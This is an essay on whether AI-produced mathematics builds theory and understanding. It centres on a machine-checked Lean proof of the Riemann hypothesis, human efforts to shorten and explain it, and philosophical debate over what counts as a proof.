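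Thurston considered formal proofs "mostly irrelevant" at the time, but he foresaw the main difficulty in building a library of them. Each small piece of mathematics can be formalised in many ways, and someone has to choose definitions that work together. He joked that mathematicians would spend their time on international standards commissions. Mathlib's reviewers now do much of the work of choosing compatible definitions, which makes the library closer to a theory than a list of checked theorems would be.

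### Rav on what proofs contain

Thurston's claim is about the aim of mathematics. Rav (1999), in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, makes the related claim that mathematicians keep their knowledge in proofs much more than in theorems. According to zbMATH's review of the paper, Rav sees theorems mainly as tags that help people find their way among the proofs.

Rav argues for this by imagining a machine, PYTHIAGORA, that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. If proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians with such a machine could stop proving things. Rav thinks this would be a great loss. In a passage that *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) quotes, he says that the essence of mathematics lies in "inventing methods, tools, strategies and concepts", and that people usually invent these while looking for proofs.

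If PYTHIAGORA had returned "true" for the prime number theorem in 1859, for example, mathematicians would have had less reason to study the zeros of the zeta function or to develop Hadamard's theory. Even a wrong proof can contain a useful method. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem failed, but Percy Heawood used Kempe's colour swaps to prove that five colours are always enough, and later work on the four-colour theorem also relied on those swaps.

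Rav understates what an oracle like PYTHIAGORA could contribute. Someone could ask it thousands of questions, notice a pattern in the answers and build a theory to explain it. But they would first need the concepts to state the questions. Before Riemann, for example, nobody could have asked whether ζ(1 + it) is ever zero.

AI systems differ from the oracle because they supply proofs, so Rav's argument gives no reason to think that a machine-written proof lacks methods. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, accepts that people may learn new constructions and strategies from these systems, but expects understanding to lag far behind the supply of certified proofs. If the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains a new method, it will be of little use to mathematicians until someone identifies it.

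### Gowers's defence of problem solvers

Some good mathematicians set out to solve problems rather than build theories. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Gowers distinguishes mathematicians who solve problems to understand mathematics better from those who seek that understanding so that they can solve problems. Michael Atiyah, who said he had almost never started with a particular goal except understanding, belongs to the first culture, and Paul Erdős, who left behind an enormous number of problems, belongs to the second. Gowers thinks that most mathematicians see some truth in both attitudes, but that theory builders have more prestige and often dismiss combinatorics, his own field, as a collection of unrelated puzzles.

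He replies that combinatorics does have a structure, but that the structure comes from general principles rather than general theorems. His best example is a proof by Erdős. Every pair of N points is joined by a red or blue line, and Erdős wanted to know how large N can be before there must be k points whose connecting lines all have the same colour. Erdős coloured each line at random instead of designing a clever colouring.

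For k = 10 and N = 100, the calculation is short. Ten points have 45 connecting lines, so the chance that all of them match is 2 × (1/2)⁴⁵ = 1/2⁴⁴. There are 17,310,309,456,440 ways to choose ten points from 100, so the average number of matching sets in a random colouring is

17,310,309,456,440 / 17,592,186,044,416 ≈ 0.98.

Since the average is below 1, at least one colouring has no matching set. This proves that such a colouring exists but does not describe one.

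Gowers says the result is famous for the idea behind it. A mathematician who has understood the proof knows to try a random example whenever the best examples seem likely to be evenly spread out. That advice is too vague to be a theorem, so Lean cannot check it. A formal library could contain every theorem in combinatorics and still leave out the kind of idea that Gowers thinks organises the subject.

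He also predicted that lowering the upper bound in this problem from 4ᵏ to cᵏ, for some constant c less than 4, would almost certainly require a major new technique. Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe proved such a bound in 2023, and other mathematicians have since adapted their method to related problems.

Gowers's essay is a good defence of problem solvers, but not of a stock of unexplained solutions. He values a solution for what it teaches the next problem solver, and agrees with Atiyah that the results that last are the ones people can organise and pass on. If a theory can include methods as well as definitions and theorems, his problem solvers are building one too, though less explicitly.

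### Bessis on the theorem economy

If understanding is the goal, it may seem strange that mathematicians give most of their rewards for theorems. Bessis explains why they do, and why he thinks AI will make the arrangement fail. His argument has five steps:

1. Mathematics aims at human understanding. Theorems belong to what Bessis calls "official math", while the intuition and mental techniques behind them are "secret math".
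2. Understanding is hard to measure, but someone who proved a hard theorem usually needed a new insight to do it.
3. Mathematicians therefore gave jobs and prestige to people who proved hard theorems, and very little to people who wrote definitions or explanations.
4. AI can prove a hard theorem without giving anyone a new insight, so theorems stop being a good measure.
5. If the credit still goes to whoever gets there first, few people have a reason to turn a machine's proof into something others can use.

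Tao makes a similar point with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable when people make it their target. Solving problems used to produce new techniques, trained students and textbooks too, so it could serve as a measure of them all. A system that optimises only for solutions need not produce these other things.

Bessis's main example is Maryna Viazovska's proof about the densest packing of equal balls in eight dimensions. A group of mathematicians had been working for years to formalise it. The AI company Math Inc joined them, drew on their work, went silent, and then announced that its system had finished the formalisation. The result was about 200,000 lines of Lean that no person had audited. In Bessis's view, it offers no intelligible interface, meaning a set of clear definitions and lemmas that other projects could build on. Because the honour of the first formalisation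 was gone, there was little reward left for tidying up the code.

He expects formal mathematics to split as a result. Mathlib would remain intelligible, and an unintelligible library, which he calls "Mathslop", would grow beside it. Its theorems would certainly be true, but nobody would have understood their proofs.

Step 2 was never entirely reliable. Thurston's theorems on foliations took great insight, but much of that insight did not reach other people. Bessis says his own definitions were worth more than the theorem that made his reputation. AI has made this weakness much worse because it can produce theorems so quickly.

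### Could AI make the results readable?

The split may not last if AI systems can also rewrite their results for people. Some evidence suggests they can write well enough. In the second batch of the First Proof project, experts graded AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for both correctness and exposition. Tao reports that for seven of the ten, at least one system's solution needed at most minor revisions. The project used models that were public in May 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

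Tao has two reservations about AI-written proofs. They often dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the new ideas, though later models may well correct this. They can also be too smooth. In a proof written by a person, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows readers where the difficulty is. Tao learned a great deal by struggling through Jean Bourgain's terse papers. A system could mark the hard steps deliberately, but it would have to identify the steps people find hard, which may not be the ones that took it the most computing time.

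Making Math Inc's 200,000 lines readable would not be enough to make them part of the Mathlib library. Someone would also have to choose definitions that suit many other projects, replace special lemmas with general ones and remove whatever Mathlib already contains. Bessis's argument does not rule out AI doing this work. In his fifth step, he claims only that nobody has much reason to ask for it.

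That makes incentives the real problem, and verification did not cause them. Mathlib is both verified and intelligible, and the bad incentives are older than AI. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's reason to write it up. Companies also have strong reasons to be first. Silicon Reckoner's *this years nasem meeting* quotes the philosopher Fenner Tanswell's worst case, in which rival companies' agents finish every open project before human mathematicians can contribute.

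Tao would give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and canonicalisation. *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) proposes "comprehension residencies", paid positions for mathematicians who study important machine-made proofs, simplify them and extract their ideas. Each resident would be required to deliver an explanation, but not to publish a new theorem.

These are sensible proposals, but they bring back the difficulty in step 2. Theorems became the basis for professional credit because everyone could agree on whether someone had proved one. A hiring committee that rewards explanations has to judge which ones helped people, and AI can produce fluent explanations as easily as proofs. The committee would probably have to wait to see whether other mathematicians used the ideas.

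### Do AI systems build theories?

Programs proposed mathematical concepts long before language models existed. In 1976 Douglas Lenat's program AM began with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets. It varied and combined them, and pursued the ones that its rules scored as interesting. It found the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. Then it stopped producing good ideas, and critics argued that Lenat's rules had led it to concepts he already knew.

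In 2025 George Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write the scoring rules instead. In their environment, FERMAT, a program builds new concepts from old ones, makes conjectures about them and tries to prove those conjectures. The language model repeatedly revised the formula that scores how interesting each concept is. The revised formulas were better than handwritten ones at leading the program to standard concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields. This is progress on Lenat's problem, but those concepts were already known.

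Other systems find examples from which someone can guess a general rule. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, has a language model rewrite a program that constructs some mathematical object, and keeps the versions that score best. In 2025 Tao and three collaborators tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. In some cases it also went from a few particular values to a formula for all values, which is a conjecture until someone proves it.

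By late 2026 AI systems had gone much further in proving theorems, but that is only indirect evidence about theory building. People had already posed the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release. The proofs are slightly more informative, because a system that writes millions of lines of Lean has to choose many intermediate statements and usually some definitions. It is therefore already doing two of a theory builder's jobs, at least for its own purposes. People or other systems would have to try using its choices on other problems to find out whether they are any good there.

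Park thinks language models search well inside a settled framework, but only a person can recognise that a new subject needs a different kind of mathematics. He offers no test of this claim, but the number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed something close to one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) calls it the "AlphaZero Test", after the program that learned chess and Go from their rules alone. To pass, a theorem prover must decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, with no outside data or theory.

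The conjecture concerns the coefficients of an infinite product:

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴… = x − 24x² + 252x³ − 1472x⁴ + …

The number τ(n) is the coefficient of xⁿ in the expansion of the infinite product x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴⋯. In 1916, Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured that τ(p) lies between −2p^(11/2) and 2p^(11/2) for every prime p. For p = 2, the limits are about ±90.5, and τ(2) is −24. A student can understand the conjecture, but Pierre Deligne's proof in the 1970s relied on a large geometric theory that Alexander Grothendieck and others had spent years building.

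If a system passed the test with a proof that contained something like Grothendieck's theory, it would be hard to deny that the system could build theories. If it passed with a very long calculation instead, that would be more like Selberg and Erdős's work on the primes, and would show that the theorem never needed the theory. We would learn less from a failure, since no person has proved the conjecture from its bare statement either. Because the test supplies the question, it cannot show whether a system would have thought to ask it.

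### Is a library that nobody can navigate a theory?

Large AI-written libraries already exist. One is Tau Ceti, which contains Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Another is Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which by a rough comparison has about 440 lines of code per theorem, while Mathlib has about eight. The two projects may count small lemmas differently, and Fermat's Last Theorem is much harder than most of what is in Mathlib. Still, a library with so few separately stated results for its length gives other projects less to reuse.

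If such libraries grow until no person can find anything in them without help, whether they are still theories depends on whom they are organised for. Avigad's account of understanding as a set of abilities applies to machines as well as people, so a library could be a theory for an AI system if its definitions and lemmas help the system solve new problems, adapt old arguments and identify what several results have in common. Researchers could test this by giving one system the library and another only Mathlib, and setting both the same new problems. If the first did no better, the library would be just a store of results.

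For people, the same library would be more like PYTHIAGORA with proofs attached. They could ask it for a lemma and get a correct one, but they couldn't look through it to learn how a subject fits together. Enayat compares this future with Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which generations of scientists build an academic discipline around an alien ocean they never understand. He also allows for a better outcome, in which AI reveals structures that people can study once they know where to look, as slow-motion photography did for movement.

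AI systems may also need organised mathematics. Tao points out that they learned from theories that mathematicians had spent centuries rebuilding and simplifying. If most new mathematics came as unsorted proofs, later systems would have worse material to learn from, unless people or the systems themselves organised it.

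## Can people come to understand a proof that only machines have checked?

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof on 21 November 2026, nobody could say how it worked. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that week, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Several mathematicians had already begun to work out the argument, using AI systems to help read the code. Five days after the announcement, a team at Anthropic posted a version about 200 times shorter.

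### How the argument goes

The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki published a map of the argument, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It has 14 components, with links to the Lean code behind them, and three main stages. The first two concern sums over the primes such as this one:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y

Here n runs over the whole numbers up to y, Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The last two terms cancel the expected growth of the sum, so G(y) reflects irregularities in the primes. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of ln 2π. At y = 10, G(y) is about 1.861 and ln 2π is about 1.838, so they differ by 0.023, which is within the bound of 0.146.

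The first stage adds up sums of this kind with positive weights and shows that the total is at most y^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as you like. This bound holds for every y in certain windows from Y to Y^(3/2), which is enough for the proof. A window starting at 10,000, for example, would run to 1,000,000. There are such windows beyond any given point.

The second stage shows that if such a ceiling exists, no zero can lie to the right of Riemann's line. A zero with real part 0.6 would make the sum swing up and down by amounts that grow like y^0.6. With ε = 0.01 the ceiling grows only like y^0.59, so the upward swings would eventually exceed it. The proof must also show that other zeros cannot cancel these swings inside the windows. It does this using the Mellin transform, which separates the contributions of different zeros. The positive weights ensure that the contribution of the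 zero in question does not vanish.

The last stage uses a symmetry of the zeta function that pairs each nontrivial zero s with another at 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second stage ruled out, so all the nontrivial zeros must have real part 1/2.

Naskręcki finds the difficulty in the first stage. Two kernels separately checked that the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof of the ceiling depends on a huge amount of number theory. Its main tool is the *theta lift*, which turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. To bound a sum up to x, the proof chains together about √x theta lifts, or about a million when x is 10¹².

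Alpöge traces this idea to a method Sergei Stepanov developed in the 1960s. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting each repeated zero as many times as it repeats. So if it vanishes m times at each of N points, N is at most D/m. Stepanov used this to bound the number of solutions of equations over finite fields, where an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart of a repeated zero, but in Alpöge's account each theta lift acts as one more repetition. The analogy makes it less surprising that the first stage gives an upper bound but no lower bound, because counting zeros also gives only upper bounds. It does not explain why theta lifts can take the place of repeated zeros.

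Michael Rubinstein tried to fill in the details in a guide, with help from the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first draft, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the next day's had 265. Rubinstein treats only the zeta function. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which he derives from published theorems, and a main inequality, which he does not prove. The inequality is an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. In the longer draft, he reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which he proves outright. He also works through the simplest case in full. That case comes from the lemniscate, a curve shaped like a figure eight.

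On 2 December Olga Holtz posted a shorter derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026). It requires controlling an average of a prime sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, and Holtz shows that these points are enough to detect any zero to the right of the line. The arithmetic bound is again missing, as Holtz states in the abstract.

Rubinstein and Holtz therefore explain how a bound on primes leads to the Riemann hypothesis, but readers still have to rely on Lean for the bound. Experts could probably have worked out much of this explanation themselves, since Edmund Landau was using one-sided bounds to locate zeros more than a century ago. Still, the guides are useful because they show readers exactly what they don't yet understand. Lean has not checked that Rubinstein's AI-assisted prose matches the code, but a number theorist can take one of the thirteen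 hypotheses and try to prove it.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released *grh-lean*, in which he, colleagues and Claude rewrote the whole proof. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable, extensively documented edition of about 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems as the original.

Rubinstein had checked the compact edition by the next day. All 794 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed that the statements were the agreed ones, and six kernels accepted the proof. The computers at Waterloo could not run Comparator's sandbox, but Andrew Sutherland ran the same check with the sandbox and got the same result.

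Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting everything that the final theorems did not use. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that this removed only about 8% of the code and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final theorems therefore used nearly all of the 17 million lines, even though a much shorter proof was possible.

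Sernau took a different approach, replacing defined terms with their definitions until the proof was one long, flat derivation. This exposed simplifications that the divisions between files had hidden. After making them, Sernau's team reorganized the result into definitions and lemmas. Some parts needed new arguments. One let the team remove everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, which concerns number systems built from roots of 1. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people gave directions and suggestions. Jay reports Sernau's warning that no mathematician had yet read the whole new version and that no paper accompanied it.

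The length of the original written version is also uncertain. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that three days after the announcement, Alpöge called his figure of more than 250,000 pages a joke and gave 60,000 instead. Alpöge had let the text run as long as possible because he could not produce anything readable anyway, and he expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

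The correction affects an estimate of how long a written version of the compact proof would be. Jay assumed that 14.7 million lines of code correspond to 250,000 pages and concluded that 76,000 lines would take fewer than 1,300. With 60,000 pages, the same method gives

60,000 × 76,000 / 14,700,000 ≈ 310 pages.

That is hardly more than Rubinstein's draft, which leaves out the hardest part. A line of compact code probably contains more mathematics than a line of the original, so neither estimate is reliable.

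### Does a shorter proof explain more?

Shortening the proof made it possible for one person to read it. Someone reading 500 lines a day would need about 93 years for the original, 600 days for the readable edition and 152 days for the compact edition. The new version also builds faster. Jay reports that an ordinary machine with 12 processor cores can build it in one or two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. This makes it easier to experiment with, because someone can change a hypothesis in one lemma and soon find out which later steps fail. Anthropic also released the new code under an open licence, which the original lacked, so anyone may modify and share it.

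Stan Letovsky, whose 1980s doctoral thesis was on how people and machines understand programs, argues that length matters for a more basic reason. Letovsky studied transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software, and also built a system that looked for familiar patterns, or *motifs*, in a program and replaced each one with a call to a named routine. Letovsky hoped that a program made of known parts would be shorter and easier to understand.

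In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) applies the same idea to proofs. He suggests measuring a proof's length relative to a shared library, so that the definition of a group, for example, does not add to the length for a reader who already knows it. An author can also shorten a proof by noticing and naming a repeated pattern. Sometimes the pattern is visible only after someone has expanded the existing definitions, which is close to what Sernau describes doing.

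The theorem about sums of two squares gives a small example. For three factors, an AI system might produce this identity:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²)(e² + f²) = (ace − bde − adf − bcf)² + (acf − bdf + ade + bce)²

Lean can confirm it in one step, but the eight products on the right look arbitrary. Now write p for ac − bd and q for ad + bc. The rule for two factors says that (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = p² + q², and the long identity becomes

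(p² + q²)(e² + f²) = (pe − qf)² + (pf + qe)².

This is the rule for two factors again. A reader who sees that can write down the identity for four factors without Lean, but would have found that very hard from the first version.

Letovsky allows that comprehensibility may depend on more than size. Sernau's two editions suggest that it does, since the readable one is four times as long as the compact one. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador suggests a stricter condition, that a theory gives a feeling of understanding when it is small enough to run in a person's head, and even 76,000 lines are far too many for that.

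Some proofs are short and still baffling. In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether three rules are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of "or" make no difference. The other is

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x.

Alfred Tarski and others failed to settle the question. In October 1996, after a search of about eight days, EQP, a program that William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that the rules are enough. Its proof fits on a page or so, but the intermediate formulas are deeply nested combinations of "or" and "not" with no evident purpose. Readers did know the proof's goal, because Steve Winker had already shown that it was enough to find elements c and d for which not(c or d) = not c, and EQP found them.

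Several people then rewrote EQP's proof for human readers. One of them, Louis Kauffman, drew boxes in place of the nested brackets so that repeated patterns stood out. People could do this because the proof was short and needed no advanced theory, but they still had to find the patterns.

The shortening of the Riemann proof is also evidence about whether Claude understands it, because finding redundant steps and replacing one argument with another are among the abilities that Avigad associates with understanding. But a system could also shorten a proof with little grasp of the whole, by trying many small replacements and keeping those that the kernel accepts. We could tell the difference by asking Claude new questions, such as where the proof needs each hypothesis. In either case, the shortening does not show that any person understands the result, but it gives people a text they could study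 and a good reason to think that the argument is simpler than it first looked.

### Why some AI proofs are easier to follow

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Terence Tao listed three AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked them as follows:

| Result | What people had on 20 November |
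|---|---|
| Smooth solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down in finite time | A proof that people can read, with a Lean version |
| The same is true of the Navier–Stokes equations when no outside force acts on the fluid | A technically readable paper with a clear strategy, which still needs proper writing, and a Lean version |
| GRH | Lean code alone |

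Alpöge worked on all three with AI, so the use of AI can't explain the difference. One likely factor is that Tristan Buckmaster, who studies the equations of fluids, co-authored the first two. The Navier–Stokes proof also follows a route that experts had expected to work. A computer found an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Specialists already knew this plan, so they could tell what each part of the proof was for.

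An AI proof can be easy to follow even when nobody expected its method. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede mention that an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős's in May 2026. The conjecture is about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

In a large square grid with spacing 1, a typical point has four others at distance 1. It has 16 others at distance √65, counting all directions, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². If you shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, those 16 points are at unit distance. Using 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 instead of 65 gives 32. Larger grids allow products of more primes, so the number of pairs at unit distance grows slightly faster than the number of points, n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has many more such pairs, which means that for every δ > 0 the number of pairs is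 less than n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

The grid consists of the Gaussian integers, and the AI system replaced them with larger number systems that contain many more numbers of size 1. Projecting part of such a system onto the plane gives sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ and arbitrarily large n. Number theorists had known these advanced tools for decades, and only their use in this problem was new. Mathematicians soon wrote their own account of the argument, and Will Sawin adapted the argument to get an explicit δ of about 0.014.

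The Riemann proof also uses known tools, but it needs far more of them. Tao's early impression was that it uses "the full power" of modern work on the Langlands programme, which links number theory to highly symmetric functions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited in Torres's digest, said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

Zador tried to measure this breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The steps of the Riemann proof were spread over 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. Both figures were higher than those for the other four proofs, which included Fermat's Last Theorem. The sorting was automatic and based on the names of files and results, so the numbers are rough. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, another map of the code, a program's assignments of files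 to fields matched a language model's reading only about half the time. But the ranking fits what Tao and Nuccio say, and it suggests that few people could judge every part of the proof on their own.

Breadth is less of an obstacle if people can divide the work. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds what this argument needs, including a good deal of established theory that Mathlib lacked. An expert in one of those theories can skip its construction and ask how the proof uses it. By December such experts were involved. One was Jack Thorne, whom Plus Maths interviewed after a packed talk in Cambridge (*Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). He works on the links between symmetric functions and equations in whole numbers, which the first stage of the proof depends on.

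Still, no full account had appeared by early December. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute was waiting for mathematicians to understand the proof before awarding the prize.

### What people learn by writing the Lean themselves

People can also come to understand a proof while they formalise it. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, who had won the Fields Medal two years earlier, challenged the Lean community to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem concerns *liquid vector spaces*, which are part of a new way to combine algebra with analysis. Scholze thought the proof was right but was not completely sure, and suspected few other people had gone through the details. Johan Commelin led a group that took up the challenge, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The group checked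 the hardest part within about six months and finished in July 2022.

Scholze said that the project taught him why his own proof works. At one point the proof moves from the real numbers to a different number system, and he had not understood why this was necessary. To formalise that part, the group had to prove a standard lemma about convex shapes (a shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points). When Scholze saw how much convex geometry they needed, he realised that the move turns a problem about non-convex shapes over the real numbers into one about convex shapes over the integers. Commelin also found a simpler substitute for one of the proof's more advanced ingredients.

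The group had advantages that readers of the Riemann code lack. They began with a written proof whose author could answer questions, and they wrote an outline linking each lemma to the Lean code. They also did most of the formalising by hand, so whenever a step was awkward, somebody had to ask why. Claude wrote the Riemann code, so no person learned anything from writing it.

Alpöge can answer some questions about the proof. Tao expected that having a human author to talk to would help, and an author can explain things that are not clear from the code, such as the connection with Stepanov's method. But Alpöge has said that Claude was far ahead of him near the end and he has little mastery of some of the subjects involved. He is a good source on where the argument came from, but probably a weaker one on why its hardest estimates hold.

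### Questions to put to an argument

In October 2026, a month before the Riemann announcement, Tao proposed a way to use AI to improve people's understanding. Several new arguments, some of them by AI, had just ruled out *Siegel zeros*, which are hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions that lie on the real line extremely close to 1. Tao had written a sketch of one of these arguments. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) then asked people to have AI systems extract a number from each argument so that the arguments could be compared.

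The number comes from Gauss's list of nine number systems with unique factorisation, which correspond to d = 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. If there were a tenth, with a large value of d, an associated L-function would have the value

L(1, χ) = π/√d.

With such a small value at 1, the L-function would have a real zero roughly 1/√d away from 1. Ruling out such zeros with explicit constants therefore gives an upper bound on d. Dorian Goldfeld's work in the 1970s gave a bound of e^7000, which has more than 3,000 digits, and Joseph Oesterlé later lowered it to e^55, or about 8 × 10²³.

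Tao wanted the best possible bound from each new argument, without using the method Kurt Heegner had used to prove Gauss's list complete. If a bound were low enough, a computer could check the remaining cases, which would complete a new proof that there is no tenth system. The bounds would also show which version of an argument is strongest, and trying to lower them might lead to new ideas.

The proof of GRH has since ruled out Siegel zeros, but the exercise still has value because its aim was to learn how the arguments differ.

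Tao has AI systems work out the constants because people find this tedious. The Liquid Tensor Experiment suggests that people may miss some understanding as a result, since Scholze's insight came from the same kind of tedious work. For example, an AI system could return the bound e^40 without anyone learning which step produced it. People would learn more if they also asked which estimate weakens the bound most and what would happen if they replaced it.

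AI systems can help with questions like these, at least when there is a written argument to examine. On 20 November Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a separate 940-page draft proof of GRH that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours. Finding a suspicious step is easier than explaining a correct argument, but both require the system to track what depends on what over hundreds of pages.

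A good question about the Riemann proof would be what happens if the chain of theta lifts is shorter. The proof uses about √x lifts to bound a sum up to x. With only x^(1/4), the method might still give a weaker ceiling that excludes some zeros, or it might give nothing. Lean can check a proposed answer, but finding one requires knowing what each lift contributes to the ceiling, which neither Rubinstein's guide nor Holtz's derivation explains yet.

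## Should a derivation that nobody can follow count as a proof?

By early December 2026 several kernels had accepted the Riemann proof, but nobody could fully explain its hardest stage. De Toffoli and Duede wrote about it under a title that puts "proof" in quotation marks. The dispute over that word mixes three questions: whether the theorem is settled, whether the Lean project is a proof of it, and who deserves credit for what. Someone can be certain that the hypothesis is true, deny that the project's 17 million lines of code are a proof, and still think Alpöge deserves a prize.

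### The Standard View and its main difficulty

According to the Standard View, a written proof is correct when it warrants the existence of a corresponding formal proof. The philosopher James Owen Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson describe several versions of this view in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. Yacin Hamami requires that someone could translate the written proof into a formal one by routine work. Jody Azzouni requires only that the written proof convince readers that a formal one exists. In a 2021 passage they quote, Avigad holds that anyone who judges a written proof correct is in effect judging that a formal proof exists, even if they would not describe it that way.

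The view explains why mathematicians nearly always end up agreeing about proofs. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives an extreme example. In 2011 Edward Nelson announced that the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for arithmetic, contradict one another. Hardly any other mathematicians believed this, but nobody had to argue about first principles. When someone pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, Nelson accepted the correction and withdrew the claim.

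The main difficulty is that formal proofs are long and fragile. Suppose that one has 10,000 steps, and that a careful reader misjudges one step in 1,000. The chance of judging every step correctly is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. Mathematicians judge written proofs far more reliably than that, and they hardly ever produce the formal version. So if their judgements are really about formal proofs, it is hard to see how they get them right.

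Avigad answers that written mathematics tolerates small errors, and that a proof which can be formalised in one way can usually be formalised in many. To see how much the alternatives help, suppose, again with invented numbers, that an argument has 20 main steps and that any given way of filling in a step works 90% of the time. With only one way to fill in each step, the whole argument succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With two independent ways, a step fails only when both do, and the probability rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

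Klowden and Tao use the word "smell" for the impression that experienced mathematicians get of an argument before checking any steps. A misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, but readers who can see how the argument isolates and deals with each difficulty have reason to think that someone could repair a local mistake.

This answers the difficulty well, but it makes people's reliability depend on their understanding of the argument. Nobody could judge the Riemann code by understanding it. A kernel's reliability doesn't depend on understanding, because it checks every step and almost never gets one wrong.

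Strictly, the Standard View is an account of what makes a written proof correct, and it leaves open what else may count as a proof. But its defenders could hardly deny that the Riemann code is a proof. Avigad says explicitly that a formal derivation is enough to justify the ordinary claim it expresses.

### Is correctness what makes a proof valuable?

Weatherall and Wolfson accept that mathematicians could generally formalise a correct written proof. They deny that this is what makes the proof valuable. By a proof's "epistemic value" they mean its fitness for the work that proofs do in mathematical practice, and they argue roughly as follows:

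1. The main work of proofs is to help people understand mathematical structures.
2. A formally correct proof may fail to do this, because its theorem is trivial or unconnected with the rest of mathematics, or because no person can understand the argument.
3. An argument with serious errors may do it very well.
4. So formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for epistemic value.

For the third premise they point to Henri Poincaré, who founded algebraic topology in a series of papers that began in 1895 and contained many mistakes. He claimed that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere must be a sphere. Homology measures the holes in a space. He later found a counterexample, which can be made by gluing each face of a solid dodecahedron to the opposite face after a slight twist. Every loop in this space is the edge of some surface, so homology detects no hole,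 but some loops cannot shrink to a point. Poincaré then asked whether a space in which every loop can shrink to a point must be a sphere. Work on this question, now called the Poincaré conjecture, and on its higher-dimensional versions shaped the subject for a century.

Weatherall and Wolfson also explain why correct proofs and formalisable proofs nearly always coincide. In their view, logic is a mathematical theory of how mathematicians reason, and logicians designed formal systems to fit reasoning that already worked. Saying that a proof is wrong because it cannot be formalised would be like saying that Mercury made a mistake when its orbit departed from Newton's predictions. If mathematicians came to accept a result that fitted no known formal system, they expect that logicians would look for a new system rather than tell everyone to reject the result.

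A milder precedent is Gerhard Gentzen's proof that the Peano axioms are consistent, which uses a form of induction that goes beyond those axioms. Gentzen had to go beyond them because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Logicians still value the proof, which shows that no single formal system sets the standard for all proofs. But the argument can be formalized in other systems, so it is not a counterexample to the Standard View.

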